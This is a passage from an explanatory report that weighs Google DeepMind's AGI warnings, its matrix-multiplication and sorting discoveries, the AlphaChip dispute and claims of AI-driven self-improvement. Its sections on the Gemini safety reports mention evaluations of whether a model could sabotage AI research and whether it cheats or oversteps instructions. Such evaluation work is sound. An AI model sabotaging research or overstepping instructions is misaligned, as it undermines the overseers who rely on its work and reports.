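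Hassabis has never offered to slow Google DeepMind unless others do the same. In his essay, the standards body would arrange a slowdown for all the leading laboratories. In Dublin he supported an international body for safety standards, but he had not signed a letter from more than 400 scientists calling for similar limits, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site relaying a Reuters report.

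Legg has taken much the same position. In April 2025 he told Axios that AGI "can and should be regulated" (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025). In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow its releases of frontier models without pausing them. Legg told the Financial Times the idea was "worth considering". Constantin's account of the interview includes no promise to act on it.

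This position is rational in a prisoners' dilemma, since a company that slows down alone may lose. It also means the warnings do not commit the company to anything. The DeepMind Institute has republished Hassabis's essay with a notice that the institute's pieces should not be read as Google's official view. He signed the original as chief executive and gave up that job three weeks later.

### The charge that the warnings are advertising

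A chief executive who warns that AI may soon transform civilisation and escape human control is also telling investors and customers how powerful the company's products will be. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* complains that this has become the industry's "defining tone", with an executive promising world-changing machines every few weeks and then telling society to prepare quickly. A year earlier, Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, had treated Hassabis's predictions as hype, particularly his claim that AGI would let people start colonising the galaxy in 2030.

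Hassabis himself has provided some of the evidence for the charge. He admitted to Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms, but said he wanted governments and economists to take AGI seriously. At Stanford, he accused some of his peers of being far too certain in public and said he suspected ulterior motives, such as raising money. Google DeepMind is open to the same suspicion because its chief strategy officer presents recursive self-improvement as a reason to invest.

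The best reply is that, for years, Hassabis's forecasts were poor advertising. At Davos, sitting beside the head of a rival company that was raising money, he told the audience that AGI would probably take years longer than his rival thought. People with no AI models to sell, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, have given similar warnings. Some of the harshest critics of his essay accuse him of playing down the danger. Soares objected that Hassabis writes that "even the experts disagree" without saying that they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5% or at least 50%.

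This is a strong defence of the warnings, but it supports the latest forecast less well. By October, Hassabis's dates were no longer much later than his rivals', so he could not cite them as a sign of restraint. Press accounts of his interview also contain little evidence for the change in his forecast. 澎湃新闻 attributes it partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug discovery company, which had raised $2.1 billion in May and hoped to begin its first human trials. Neither the money nor the trials would show that AI was close to matching people at everything.

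## Whether the discovered algorithms are as new as presented

Google DeepMind's critics also question how new its discoveries are. They mostly accept that the algorithms work, since anyone can check the published ones. But they object that the headlines leave out the conditions under which a record holds, and that other people had already matched the results or soon did so with simpler tools. They think the company's systems search quickly, while people still supply most of the invention.

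The best test of how new the algorithms are is matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in AI training. Google DeepMind announced records for it in 2022 and 2025.

### Why one multiplication matters

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four numbers in the answer. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, write his products as

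*p*<sub>1</sub> = (*a*<sub>11</sub> + *a*<sub>22</sub>)(*b*<sub>11</sub> + *b*<sub>22</sub>)
*p*<sub>2</sub> = (*a*<sub>21</sub> + *a*<sub>22</sub>)*b*<sub>11</sub>
*p*<sub>3</sub> = *a*<sub>11</sub>(*b*<sub>12</sub> − *b*<sub>22</sub>)
*p*<sub>4</sub> = *a*<sub>22</sub>(*b*<sub>21</sub> − *b*<sub>11</sub>)
*p*<sub>5</sub> = (*a*<sub>11</sub> + *a*<sub>12</sub>)*b*<sub>22</sub>
*p*<sub>6</sub> = (*a*<sub>21</sub> − *a*<sub>11</sub>)(*b*<sub>11</sub> + *b*<sub>12</sub>)
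*p*<sub>7</sub> = (*a*<sub>12</sub> − *a*<sub>22</sub>)(*b*<sub>21</sub> + *b*<sub>22</sub>).

Adding and subtracting these gives the four entries of the answer:

*c*<sub>11</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>4</sub> − *p*<sub>5</sub> + *p*<sub>7</sub>
*c*<sub>12</sub> = *p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>5</sub>
*c*<sub>21</sub> = *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>4</sub>
*c*<sub>22</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>6</sub>.

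For example, *p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>5</sub> comes to *a*<sub>11</sub>*b*<sub>12</sub> + *a*<sub>12</sub>*b*<sub>22</sub>, because the two terms with *a*<sub>11</sub>*b*<sub>22</sub> cancel.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it is no use when the matrix entries are single numbers. It saves work when the entries are themselves large matrices, or blocks. Multiplying two *m* × *m* blocks takes about 2*m*³ operations, while adding them takes only *m*², so for large blocks, avoiding one multiplication saves more operations than the extra additions require.

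The method works on blocks because the *a* terms always stay on the left and the *b* terms on the right. Blocks are matrices, and changing the order in which two matrices are multiplied usually changes the result, unlike with numbers.

A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again inside each one, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications to multiply two 4×4 matrices, instead of the usual 64. When the method is repeated on larger matrices, the number of multiplications grows as *N*<sup>2.8074</sup>, where *N* is the number of rows. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for the mathematics program Maple, explains that a method with 48 multiplications would lower the exponent to 2.7925.

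For matrices with 4,096 rows, six rounds of a 48-multiplication method would take 48<sup>6</sup>, or about 12.2 billion, multiplications. Strassen's method would take 13.8 billion and the usual method 68.7 billion. Practical software saves less because it stops splitting the matrices long before it reaches single numbers. Theorists have found methods with exponents as low as 2.3713, but Moran and colleagues point out that many such methods help only with astronomically large matrices.

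### AlphaTensor's record in a special arithmetic

Google DeepMind presented AlphaTensor in *Nature* in October 2022, with David Silver and Demis Hassabis among the authors. AlphaTensor turned the search for multiplication methods into a single-player game.

The game starts from a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers. The array has a 1 at position (*i*, *j*, *k*) if entry *i* of the first matrix times entry *j* of the second is a term in entry *k* of their product, and a 0 otherwise. For 4×4 matrices, the array measures 16 × 16 × 16 and contains 64 ones.

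In each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers, *u*, *v* and *w*, and subtracts *u*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub>*w*<sub>k</sub> from the number at each position (*i*, *j*, *k*). The player tries to turn the array into zeros in as few moves as possible. Each move stands for one multiplication. *u* and *v* determine which sums to multiply, and *w* determines where the product goes in the answer. Using Strassen's method twice clears the array for 4×4 matrices in 49 moves.

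AlphaTensor learned the game much as AlphaZero learned Go, with a neural network to suggest moves and a search to explore them. It cleared the 4×4 array in 47 moves, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In that arithmetic, any term that appears twice cancels out. With ordinary numbers, those terms would remain and make the answer wrong, so AlphaTensor's best result for ordinary 4×4 matrices was still 49 moves. It did set records in ordinary arithmetic for some other sizes.

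AlphaTensor had also reduced the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices from 98 to 96 in modulo 2 arithmetic. Within days, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in $\mathbb{Z}_2^{5\times5}$* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) reduced it to 95.

Kauers and Moosbauer took AlphaTensor's method and kept rewriting it until they could remove a multiplication. Their technique relies on swaps between two products that share a factor. If ⊗ joins the three lists that make up a move, then

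*a*⊗*b*⊗*c* + *a*⊗*b*′⊗*c*′ = *a*⊗(*b* + *b*′)⊗*c* + *a*⊗*b*′⊗(*c*′ − *c*).

A swap does not change the total or the number of products, but after many swaps two products may become similar enough to merge.

AlphaTensor deserves some of the credit for the 5×5 result because it supplied the starting point. The 4×4 result is more awkward for DeepMind because Kauers and Moosbauer started from the standard method, which uses 64 multiplications, and found a different method with 47 without using AlphaTensor's. A fairly simple search was therefore enough, although it helped that they already knew 47 was possible.

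### AlphaDev and the missing instruction

AlphaDev (2023) applied the same approach to sorting. It built programs one instruction at a time in assembly language, the low-level code that a processor runs, and was rewarded for correct, fast programs. It found short routines for sorting three, four or five numbers, which larger sorting programs use many times. Google DeepMind added them to a widely used C++ library and reported that sorting was up to 70% faster for short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items.

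AlphaDev's best-known improvement cut a routine for sorting three numbers from 18 instructions to 17. The old code found the smallest of *A*, *B* and *C* after it had already put *B* and *C* in order, so it only needed to compare *A* with *B*, and one instruction that copied a value was unnecessary.

Critics thought this was a small discovery for a paper in *Nature*. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist, showed the original code to GPT-4, which found the same unnecessary instruction without any special training. Cassio Neri, a programmer, published a routine for sorting three numbers that was shorter and faster than AlphaDev's. Some of the 70% probably also came from a technique programmers already knew, which is to remove branches, the points where a processor has to predict which instructions come next.

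DeepMind can fairly reply that the old code had been in the library for years and nobody had removed the instruction. GPT-4 also had an easier task, because Papailiopoulos already knew there was something to find, while AlphaDev built its routines from scratch. But critics were right that the gain was small, at under 2% for long lists, where sorting takes the most time.

### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

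In the AlphaEvolve white paper, Novikov and colleagues reported a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. They called it the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. AlphaEvolve had evolved a numerical search program, which found the method.

Some readers objected that people had needed only 46 multiplications since 1970. Two years earlier, Shmuel Winograd had published a trick based on the identity

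*x*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub> = (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub>)(*x*<sub>2</sub> + *y*<sub>1</sub>) − *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> − *y*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub>.

The right side has three multiplications instead of two, but the last two can be reused because *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> depends only on a row of the first matrix and *y*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub> only on a column of the second. In the 4×4 case, each of the 16 entries in the answer needs two new products, which makes 32. The four rows need eight more and the four columns another eight, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970, and Andreas Rosowski later found a method that also uses 46 but avoids Waksman's division by 2.

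However, these methods work only if the entries commute, meaning that their order does not matter. Multiplying out the first product on the right gives *y*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, while the left side has *x*<sub>2</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub>. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, so Winograd's trick cannot be used on blocks or repeated inside them. It roughly halves the multiplications once but does not lower the exponent. The objection is therefore correct about the number 46, but AlphaEvolve's 48 mattered because its method keeps the order and does lower the exponent.

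A more serious problem for the claim to be first is that Igor Kaporin published a method for complex 4×4 matrices in November 2024, six months before the white paper, that also uses 48 multiplications and keeps the order of the factors. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) mentions it in a footnote as a similar earlier result. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still credits AlphaEvolve with the first such method, but the publication dates suggest that Kaporin's came first.

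Kaporin also searched numerically for a method with 48 multiplications. Such a method has 2,304 coefficients, 48 for each product, which must satisfy 4,096 equations, one for each position in the tensor. Kaporin looked for complex-valued solutions using nonlinear least squares, a standard technique that repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the total error.

However, AlphaEvolve did not simply rediscover Kaporin's method. Mathematicians treat two methods as equivalent if a change of coordinates turns one into the other. For instance, *AB* equals (*AV*)(*V*<sup>−1</sup>*B*) for any invertible matrix *V*, so inserting *V* changes a method's coefficients but not the number of multiplications. Moran and colleagues proved that no such change removes the complex numbers from Kaporin's method. Dumas and colleagues found a change that removes them from AlphaEvolve's method, so the two methods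 are not equivalent.

This matters because most practical calculations use real numbers. *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a discussion on a Julia programming language forum, quotes the white paper's note that AlphaEvolve's method can also multiply real matrices. But the method does so using complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, so the extra work would far outweigh the saving of one multiplication in 49.

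Dumas and colleagues found their version by studying the method's symmetries. A group of 32 transformations produces all 48 products from two of them. The team therefore needed a change of coordinates that removed complex numbers from those two products and from four transformations that generate the group. The result uses only fractions and works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2. Moran and colleagues later turned this kind of search into a general procedure and showed that no equivalent version uses only whole numbers. The University of Lille's catalogue of fast methods now lists the version by Dumas and colleagues.

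### What the saving is worth

Another critic in the *New 4x4 algorithm found* thread called the phrase "48 scalar multiplications" misleading because the method also needs hundreds of additions and other operations. Modern processors add about as fast as they multiply, so counting only the multiplications makes little sense. The Maple post reports 1,264 additions before any optimisation.

Dumas and colleagues have since cut the extra work to 315 simple operations. Using Strassen's method twice, as written above, takes 198 additions of quarter-size blocks, 72 in the first round and 126 in the second. The new method uses 117 more simple operations to save one block multiplication. With blocks of *m* rows, the extra operations take 117*m*² arithmetic steps and the saved multiplication takes roughly 2*m*³, so the two are equal when *m* is about 59. By this count, the new method becomes faster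 for matrices with more than about 240 rows. The real threshold is probably higher, because computers also need time to move the blocks in and out of memory.

Even for very large matrices, one round saves at most one multiplication in 49, or about 2%. Fast methods also tend to build up larger rounding errors. Dumas and colleagues present a more accurate version in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), but they consider removing complex numbers only a first step toward practical use. The faster kernel in Gemini's training did not use the 48-multiplication method, since AlphaEvolve changed only the kernel's tile sizes.

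AlphaEvolve therefore found a new method, but it was not the first with 48 multiplications, and people had to rework it before it was much use for matrices of real numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists finding a 47-multiplication method for complex matrices as an unsolved problem and rates it "moderately interesting". It warns that somebody might solve the problem just by using more computing power, without learning anything about mathematics.

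### Copying AlphaEvolve

Critics have also asked whether AlphaEvolve's results depend on its evolutionary search at all. The language model may be able to produce the useful ideas without it, or people may have done the difficult part by choosing what to search for. Researchers outside Google have tested this on open-source imitations of AlphaEvolve.

*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presented an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. In one problem, which was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest total of their radii, CodeEvolve reached 2.63598, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. It passed AlphaEvolve's score for about $6, using a freely available model with 30 billion parameters.

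CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve only by tiny margins, and it lost by much more on some other problems. On one problem about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, it scored 0.881 to AlphaEvolve's 0.961, where higher is better. The comparison uses AlphaEvolve's published scores, so nobody knows whether the two systems had similar amounts of computing. Still, CodeEvolve's results show that some of AlphaEvolve's records did not require Google's models or much money.

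Assumpção and colleagues then removed evolution, so the model received the same starting prompt and program every time. Average results got worse on every problem. On a version with 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve. These results support Google DeepMind's own ablations, in which AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution.

### Simpler searches

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two much simpler methods. In the first, they asked a model for many separate programs and kept the best. In the second, they generated a batch of programs, then showed the model a random selection of those that ran before asking for more. They did not favour higher-scoring programs in either method when choosing what to show the model.

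They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each had a budget of $20 and used Gemini 2.5 models. Separate sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sampling in batches did so on six. The batch method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on four. The finding is more credible because Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there.

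The simple methods did badly on the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve had found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central one. Both reached only 438, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Gideoni and colleagues had expected this kind of problem to need repeated improvement, because language models tend to build an answer from scratch instead of extending the best known one. AlphaEvolve may also have had a far larger budget and more expert guidance. The study included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck could have affected some of the close results.

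Reformulating the problem improved results more than changing the search method did. One task was to lower a bound in an uncertainty inequality, which limits how concentrated both a function and its frequencies can be. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the methods in the study matched that. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that it covered more functions and was easier to optimise. Every method then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

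The instructions given to the system also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles includes the best known score and advice such as placing larger circles in the middle. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one run out of three with a prompt that gave little more than the task. The mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve on 67 problems also found that expert advice could make a large difference.

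Gideoni and colleagues seem to disagree with Assumpção's team about how much evolution matters, but the two teams used different models. Assumpção's team ran its tests on a fairly small one, while Gideoni's team ran its simple methods on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stronger model may need less help from the search because its first attempts are better. That would fit the later AlphaProof Nexus result, where Gemini 3.1 Pro made most of the specialised components unnecessary.

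### What the programs change as they evolve

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open-source systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run had 100 rounds, and a language model classified every edit.

The most common edits changed numerical settings, such as how many steps a program takes. Changes to a program's overall structure were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.5 times as high. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in almost every run.

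Much of what looked like late discovery in the mathematical runs was ordinary tuning. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of these runs and adjusted only their numbers, using a standard method that chooses new settings based on earlier results. After 24 trials, 13 of 15 programs were at least as good as the best one that evolution had found by the end of the run. In one case, tuning raised the score to 0.886, while evolution had reached only 0.521.

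They also took 36 moments when a search had found a new best program and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached about three-quarters of the original score. This suggests that much of a breakthrough comes from the model and the context in its prompt, and that many different programs can implement the same idea.

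High scores can also be misleading. On the competitive programming tasks, two of the four systems often produced programs that improved on the visible tests but got worse on hidden ones. Google DeepMind guarded against this by testing AlphaEvolve's kernel on matrix shapes it had held back from the search.

None of these runs used AlphaEvolve itself, and 100 rounds is short compared with the thousands of samples it can draw. Still, the tests suggest that evolution contributes less than the name "evolutionary coding agent" implies. It helps most on problems that need many small improvements to an existing answer, but on many others a good model and a well-posed problem matter more. People also do some of the most valuable work before AlphaEvolve's automatic search begins, by choosing the problem and writing the evaluator.

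### The dispute over chip placement

Google first claimed that AI was improving AI hardware several years before AlphaEvolve. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, a team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported that reinforcement learning could lay out parts of a chip in under six hours. They said the layouts matched or beat those of human experts, who could take months, and that Google had used the method for its TPUs. Google later named the system AlphaChip.

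AlphaChip places a chip's large components, such as blocks of memory, on a grid one at a time. Other software then fits in the many small components. Its reward depends on estimates of wire length and crowding in the layout. Google first trained the system on other chip designs so that it would improve with experience.

Some of the first doubts came from inside Google, where a group led by Satrajit Chatterjee reported that simulated annealing, a much older technique, did better. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one, but less and less often as the search goes on. Google declined to publish the group's paper, saying it did not meet the company's standards. It dismissed Chatterjee in 2022, and he sued.

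Andrew Kahng, a chip design expert at the University of California, San Diego, praised the original work in a *Nature* commentary. His group then tried to reproduce it, rebuilding parts Google had not released. In 2023 they reported that simulated annealing and a commercial design tool usually produced better layouts than Google's method. Kahng retracted his commentary, and *Nature* added a warning to the paper while it investigated. Igor Markov, another chip design researcher, argued that Google had not published enough data to support its claims.

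In 2024 Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied that Kahng's group had not run the method properly. They said the group had skipped the training on earlier designs, used far less computing power, stopped before the system had finished learning, and tested older kinds of chip. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip design software.

These are serious objections to the replication, because a system that learns from experience should do worse without it. But Kahng's group pointed out that Google had not released the designs it used for the earlier training, and that the notes to its open-source code reported comparable results without that training. The failed replication therefore shows that outsiders could not get the promised results from what Google had published, but not that the method failed inside the company.

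*Nature* kept the paper and published an addendum in September 2024 with more detail about the method. Google also released a pretrained version of AlphaChip and said it had used the system in several more generations of TPUs. Mirhoseini and Goldie have since left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which uses AI to design chips.

The technical dispute remains unresolved. Google's use of AlphaChip in successive TPUs suggests that its engineers find it useful, but doesn't show that it beats the best alternative. A fair test would run AlphaChip, simulated annealing and commercial tools on the same modern chip design with the same amount of computing power. But the designs that matter most are Google's own, which are trade secrets.

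## Whether the gains add up to faster AI research

Even if AlphaEvolve only recombines old ideas, it still saves Google computing time. But those savings may do little to speed up AI research overall, and the company's statements about this seem to conflict. Its October 2026 safety report found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Less than seven weeks later, Kavukcuoglu reportedly credited recursive self-improvement for the laboratory's recent progress.

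### How much one kernel can save

The best-documented gain is still the kernel in Gemini's training, which AlphaEvolve made 23% faster by finding a better rule for tile sizes. Code that runs 23% faster does the same work in 1/1.23 of the time, or about 81%, so the kernel's running time fell by about 19%. Training as a whole became 1% shorter. If *f* is the kernel's original share of training time, then

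0.187 × *f* = 0.01,

which makes *f* about 5.3%.

This share limits how much training time AlphaEvolve can save by speeding up the kernel, an example of Amdahl's law. Making the kernel infinitely fast would cut the original training time by 5.3%, including the 1% already saved. Repeated speedups of the same size would also save less each time, because each would apply to a smaller remainder. A second 23% speedup would save about 0.8% of the original training time, and a third about 0.7%.

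AI therefore has to keep finding other components to improve. It would take 69 separate savings of 1% to halve the training time, and about 110 to cut it to a third. Algorithms already become about three times as efficient each year, by the estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, so the field as a whole makes the equivalent of 110 such savings a year. On that scale, the kernel was worth

365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln 3 ≈ 3.3 days

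of normal progress. The scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources would add about two more days, if AI research got its full share of them.

These figures rest on assumptions, so three days is only a rough guide to the size of the gain. They assume that progress is smooth, although in practice it comes in jumps, and that "23% faster" refers to speed. If it means that the running time fell by 23%, the kernel's share of training was 4.3%. At a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, sixfold a year, the kernel was worth only two days. The comparison also mixes two kinds of efficiency, because estimates of algorithmic progress usually count how many calculations a model needs to reach a given level, whereas a faster kernel does the same calculations in less time.

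The saving also happens only once. A laboratory that saves three days gets its next model three days earlier, then continues at the same pace. For research itself to speed up, the savings have to become more frequent or larger. Engineers were speeding up kernels long before AlphaEvolve, so its discoveries speed up research only if they add to what the engineers would have found anyway.

A 1% gain from the kernel is still valuable to a company that spends billions on computing. But it would take many more results like it, in many different parts of the process, to noticeably change the pace of AI research.

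### The tests on Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested an earlier model's ability to speed up AI research. The report concludes that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of the company's two critical capability levels in this area, acceleration and automation. The company watches for these levels because AI might advance too fast for humans to oversee, and because a laboratory could come to depend on an AI assistant that subtly undermined its work. It also worries that malicious people could get better tools for building dangerous AI, and that one company or country could gain too large a lead.

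The main test was RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks that each take a person several hours. Google DeepMind left out two that need internet access. In one of the other five, the model has to make a training program run faster without changing what it does. In another, it has to work out the best settings for a large training run from the results of small ones.

Gemini 3 Pro had 16 two-hour attempts at each task. To reduce the chance that a few lucky runs would distort the result, the testers did 24 runs, repeatedly drew 16 of them at random, and took the best score in each draw. Using the best score is generous, but it makes sense when the model can see how well each attempt did and keep the best. On the task about training settings, the model couldn't see its scores, so the testers used the average instead.

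Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on the two tasks described above and about the same on the other three. Its overall score was still "substantially below" the alert threshold, which the company sets lower than the critical level to give an early warning.

Outside testers found a similar limit when they examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. It did better than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed when the sabotage took many steps. Google DeepMind's experts agreed that it could not yet reliably complete such a complex job without intervention.

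The conclusion about automation follows fairly directly from these results, because a model that does badly on tasks lasting a few hours is unlikely to replace a whole research team. The conclusion about acceleration is less direct, because that level depends on the actual pace of progress, and nobody can observe a model's effect on that pace until the model has been in use for a while. The company therefore inferred it from RE-Bench, reasoning that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of a researcher's job, so a model that scores poorly even there is unlikely to make much difference to the whole job.

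RE-Bench alone could not have established that conclusion, because it tested one general-purpose agent working for two hours at a time. AlphaEvolve, using an older and weaker model, had already improved Gemini's training. A laboratory could in principle speed up its research with many specialised systems of this kind even if its general model scored badly on RE-Bench. The company was probably still right, since the evidence from AlphaEvolve suggests that the effect in 2025 was tiny.

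A high RE-Bench score would be even less informative. A model could do all five tasks perfectly without making research any faster if researchers spent most of their time on other work.

### What the company found in October 2026

By the next autumn Google DeepMind had changed its approach. On 13 October, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) introduced the safety work on the first Gemini 4 model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains what it calls a holistic assessment of the risks from AI research, with two findings as headings: "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development) and "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

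The Gemini 3 Pro report listed AI research as a category of risk alongside cyber attacks and biological weapons. The Argon report puts it under loss of control, next to the assessment of whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. This makes sense because a model that does more of the research has more opportunities to interfere with it.

In the first finding, "end-to-end" means the whole path from an idea to a better model, including the experiments, the training runs and the decisions about what to try next.

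AI produces more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, according to The News International, which cited the Argon report. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement, which the newspaper defines as about three-quarters or more, rose from about 44% to 91% between April and September 2026. But around 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

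If the last two percentages describe the same set of changes, at least 79% of all changes had heavy AI involvement and also needed a person to step in repeatedly. So the typical change in September came from an engineer telling the AI what to do, looking at the result and giving it further instructions.

This supports the second finding well. Coding is clearly one of the components AI is taking over, and people are still involved. It also shows how quickly habits can change, since the share of code changes made without heavy AI involvement fell from 56% to 9% in five months.

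It is much weaker evidence about speed. A change that corrects one line counts as much as a change that introduces a new training method. An engineer who corrects an AI five times may save most of a day or almost no time. Production code also differs from the experimental code that researchers write to test an idea and often throw away. The starting point was low for a leading AI company, because Google's models had been behind at coding earlier in the year. Some of the rise probably came from engineers finally having a model worth using.

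A dramatic rise in AI coding can go with a modest effect on research. Suppose, purely for illustration, that heavy AI involvement halves the time an engineer spends on a code change, and that coding makes up 40% of the time a research project takes. With heavy AI involvement in 44% of changes, as in April, the average change would take 78% as long as it would without AI. At September's 91%, it would take about 55% as long. Coding time would therefore have fallen by 30% between April and September, making the whole project about 12% shorter. With numbers like these, engineers would feel that their work had changed completely, and the company could still truthfully report no significant acceleration from end to end.

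### What Kavukcuoglu said in November

The Financial Times published Stephen Morris's interview with Kavukcuoglu on 29 November. Other outlets repeated its claim about self-improvement in increasingly strong terms. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) said that Gemini's better performance and faster releases were related to advances in recursive self-improvement. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) called self-improvement a significant factor, and The News International called it a major one. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) said it was driving the whole series of Gemini 4 releases. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper that carries Financial Times articles in Arabic, used a headline that translates as "DeepMind: our AI models improve themselves".

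Kavukcuoglu may not have used the term "recursive self-improvement". Faisal points out that it appears in none of the interview's direct quotations, only in the newspaper's summary of what Kavukcuoglu said. The interview also gives no figure for how much the technique helped. The direct quotations are about competition. Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero" and said, "I'm 100 per cent certain that we'll be defining the frontier."

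The Financial Times may have paraphrased Kavukcuoglu accurately, and there is no sign that Google has objected, but the paraphrase doesn't show which degree of self-improvement he had in mind. Faisal describes the weakest form, in which AI helps researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find bugs. Some social media posts went much further and claimed that the company had "cracked" self-improving AI. Faisal cites a fact-check of eight such claims, which found that only three matched the interview.

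Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would never completely give up human oversight of the process, because it was wary of losing control of a superintelligence. Because of the word "completely", a company could keep this promise with anything from one person approving a final summary to engineers checking every experiment.

According to Faisal, Kavukcuoglu described on a Google DeepMind podcast earlier in November agents that controlled part of the computing power used to train the next generation of Gemini, while people still decided the direction. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) describes it as part of the computing power used to develop the next generations. Development is broader than training because it also includes the many small experiments that come before the main training run. Letting agents choose among those experiments is a much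 smaller step than letting them steer a very expensive training run.

Either way, this remark is better evidence of self-improvement than the code figures. An agent that controls computing power decides, within limits, what to try next, which AlphaEvolve leaves to people. But a slice could be 1% or 30% of the computing power, and the value of the agents' choices depends on whether they discover more per hour of computing than people do.

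### Whether both accounts can be true

The safety report and the interview can both be true, because the report compares the pace of research with its normal pace, while the interview, as the newspaper summarised it, is about what contributed to the company's progress. Suppose a laboratory triples the efficiency of its training methods in one year, with people finding all the improvements, and triples it again two years later, with AI finding half of them. AI would be a major factor in the later year's progress, but research would be no faster than before. This could easily happen if improvements get harder to find, or if researchers spend their time supervising AI instead of developing their own ideas.

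Timing probably explains little of the difference. Kavukcuoglu did have newer evidence, since three more Gemini 4 models came out after the October report. But the last of them came out on 18 November, so much of the work on all three must have been under way when the company wrote that it saw no significant acceleration.

Google's models have made real progress. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon 53 points on the testing company's general index of intelligence, 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That put Google level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and back among the top three laboratories. However, Argon was Google's first model above its smaller Flash class in more than seven months. The most recent Flash model had already scored 41, so about half of the 23-point gain came before Argon.

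Some of Argon's score may also come from longer answers. It produced an average of 62,000 tokens, or pieces of text, per task in the index, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. A model that writes more as it works can often solve harder problems, though it uses more computing for each question. This is a legitimate way to improve a product, but it is different from finding a better way to train a model.

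The pace of releases is weaker evidence of faster research than it looks. Four models came out in five weeks counting from 13 October, or seven weeks counting from 30 September, when Google was already giving Argon to selected users. They belong to one generation. 羅 explains that Carbon is for difficult problems that need long reasoning and Hydrogen is for quick everyday tasks. Neon falls between them. A company can release several versions of a model close together once the main work is done. These releases followed months of delay, so their timing may only mean that the delayed work was finally ready.

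Kavukcuoglu also attributed the company's strength to designing its own chips, building its own data centres and putting its models straight into its products. More computing power and a firmer decision to work on coding could account for much of the recovery without any help from AI, and no public evidence shows how much each cause contributed.

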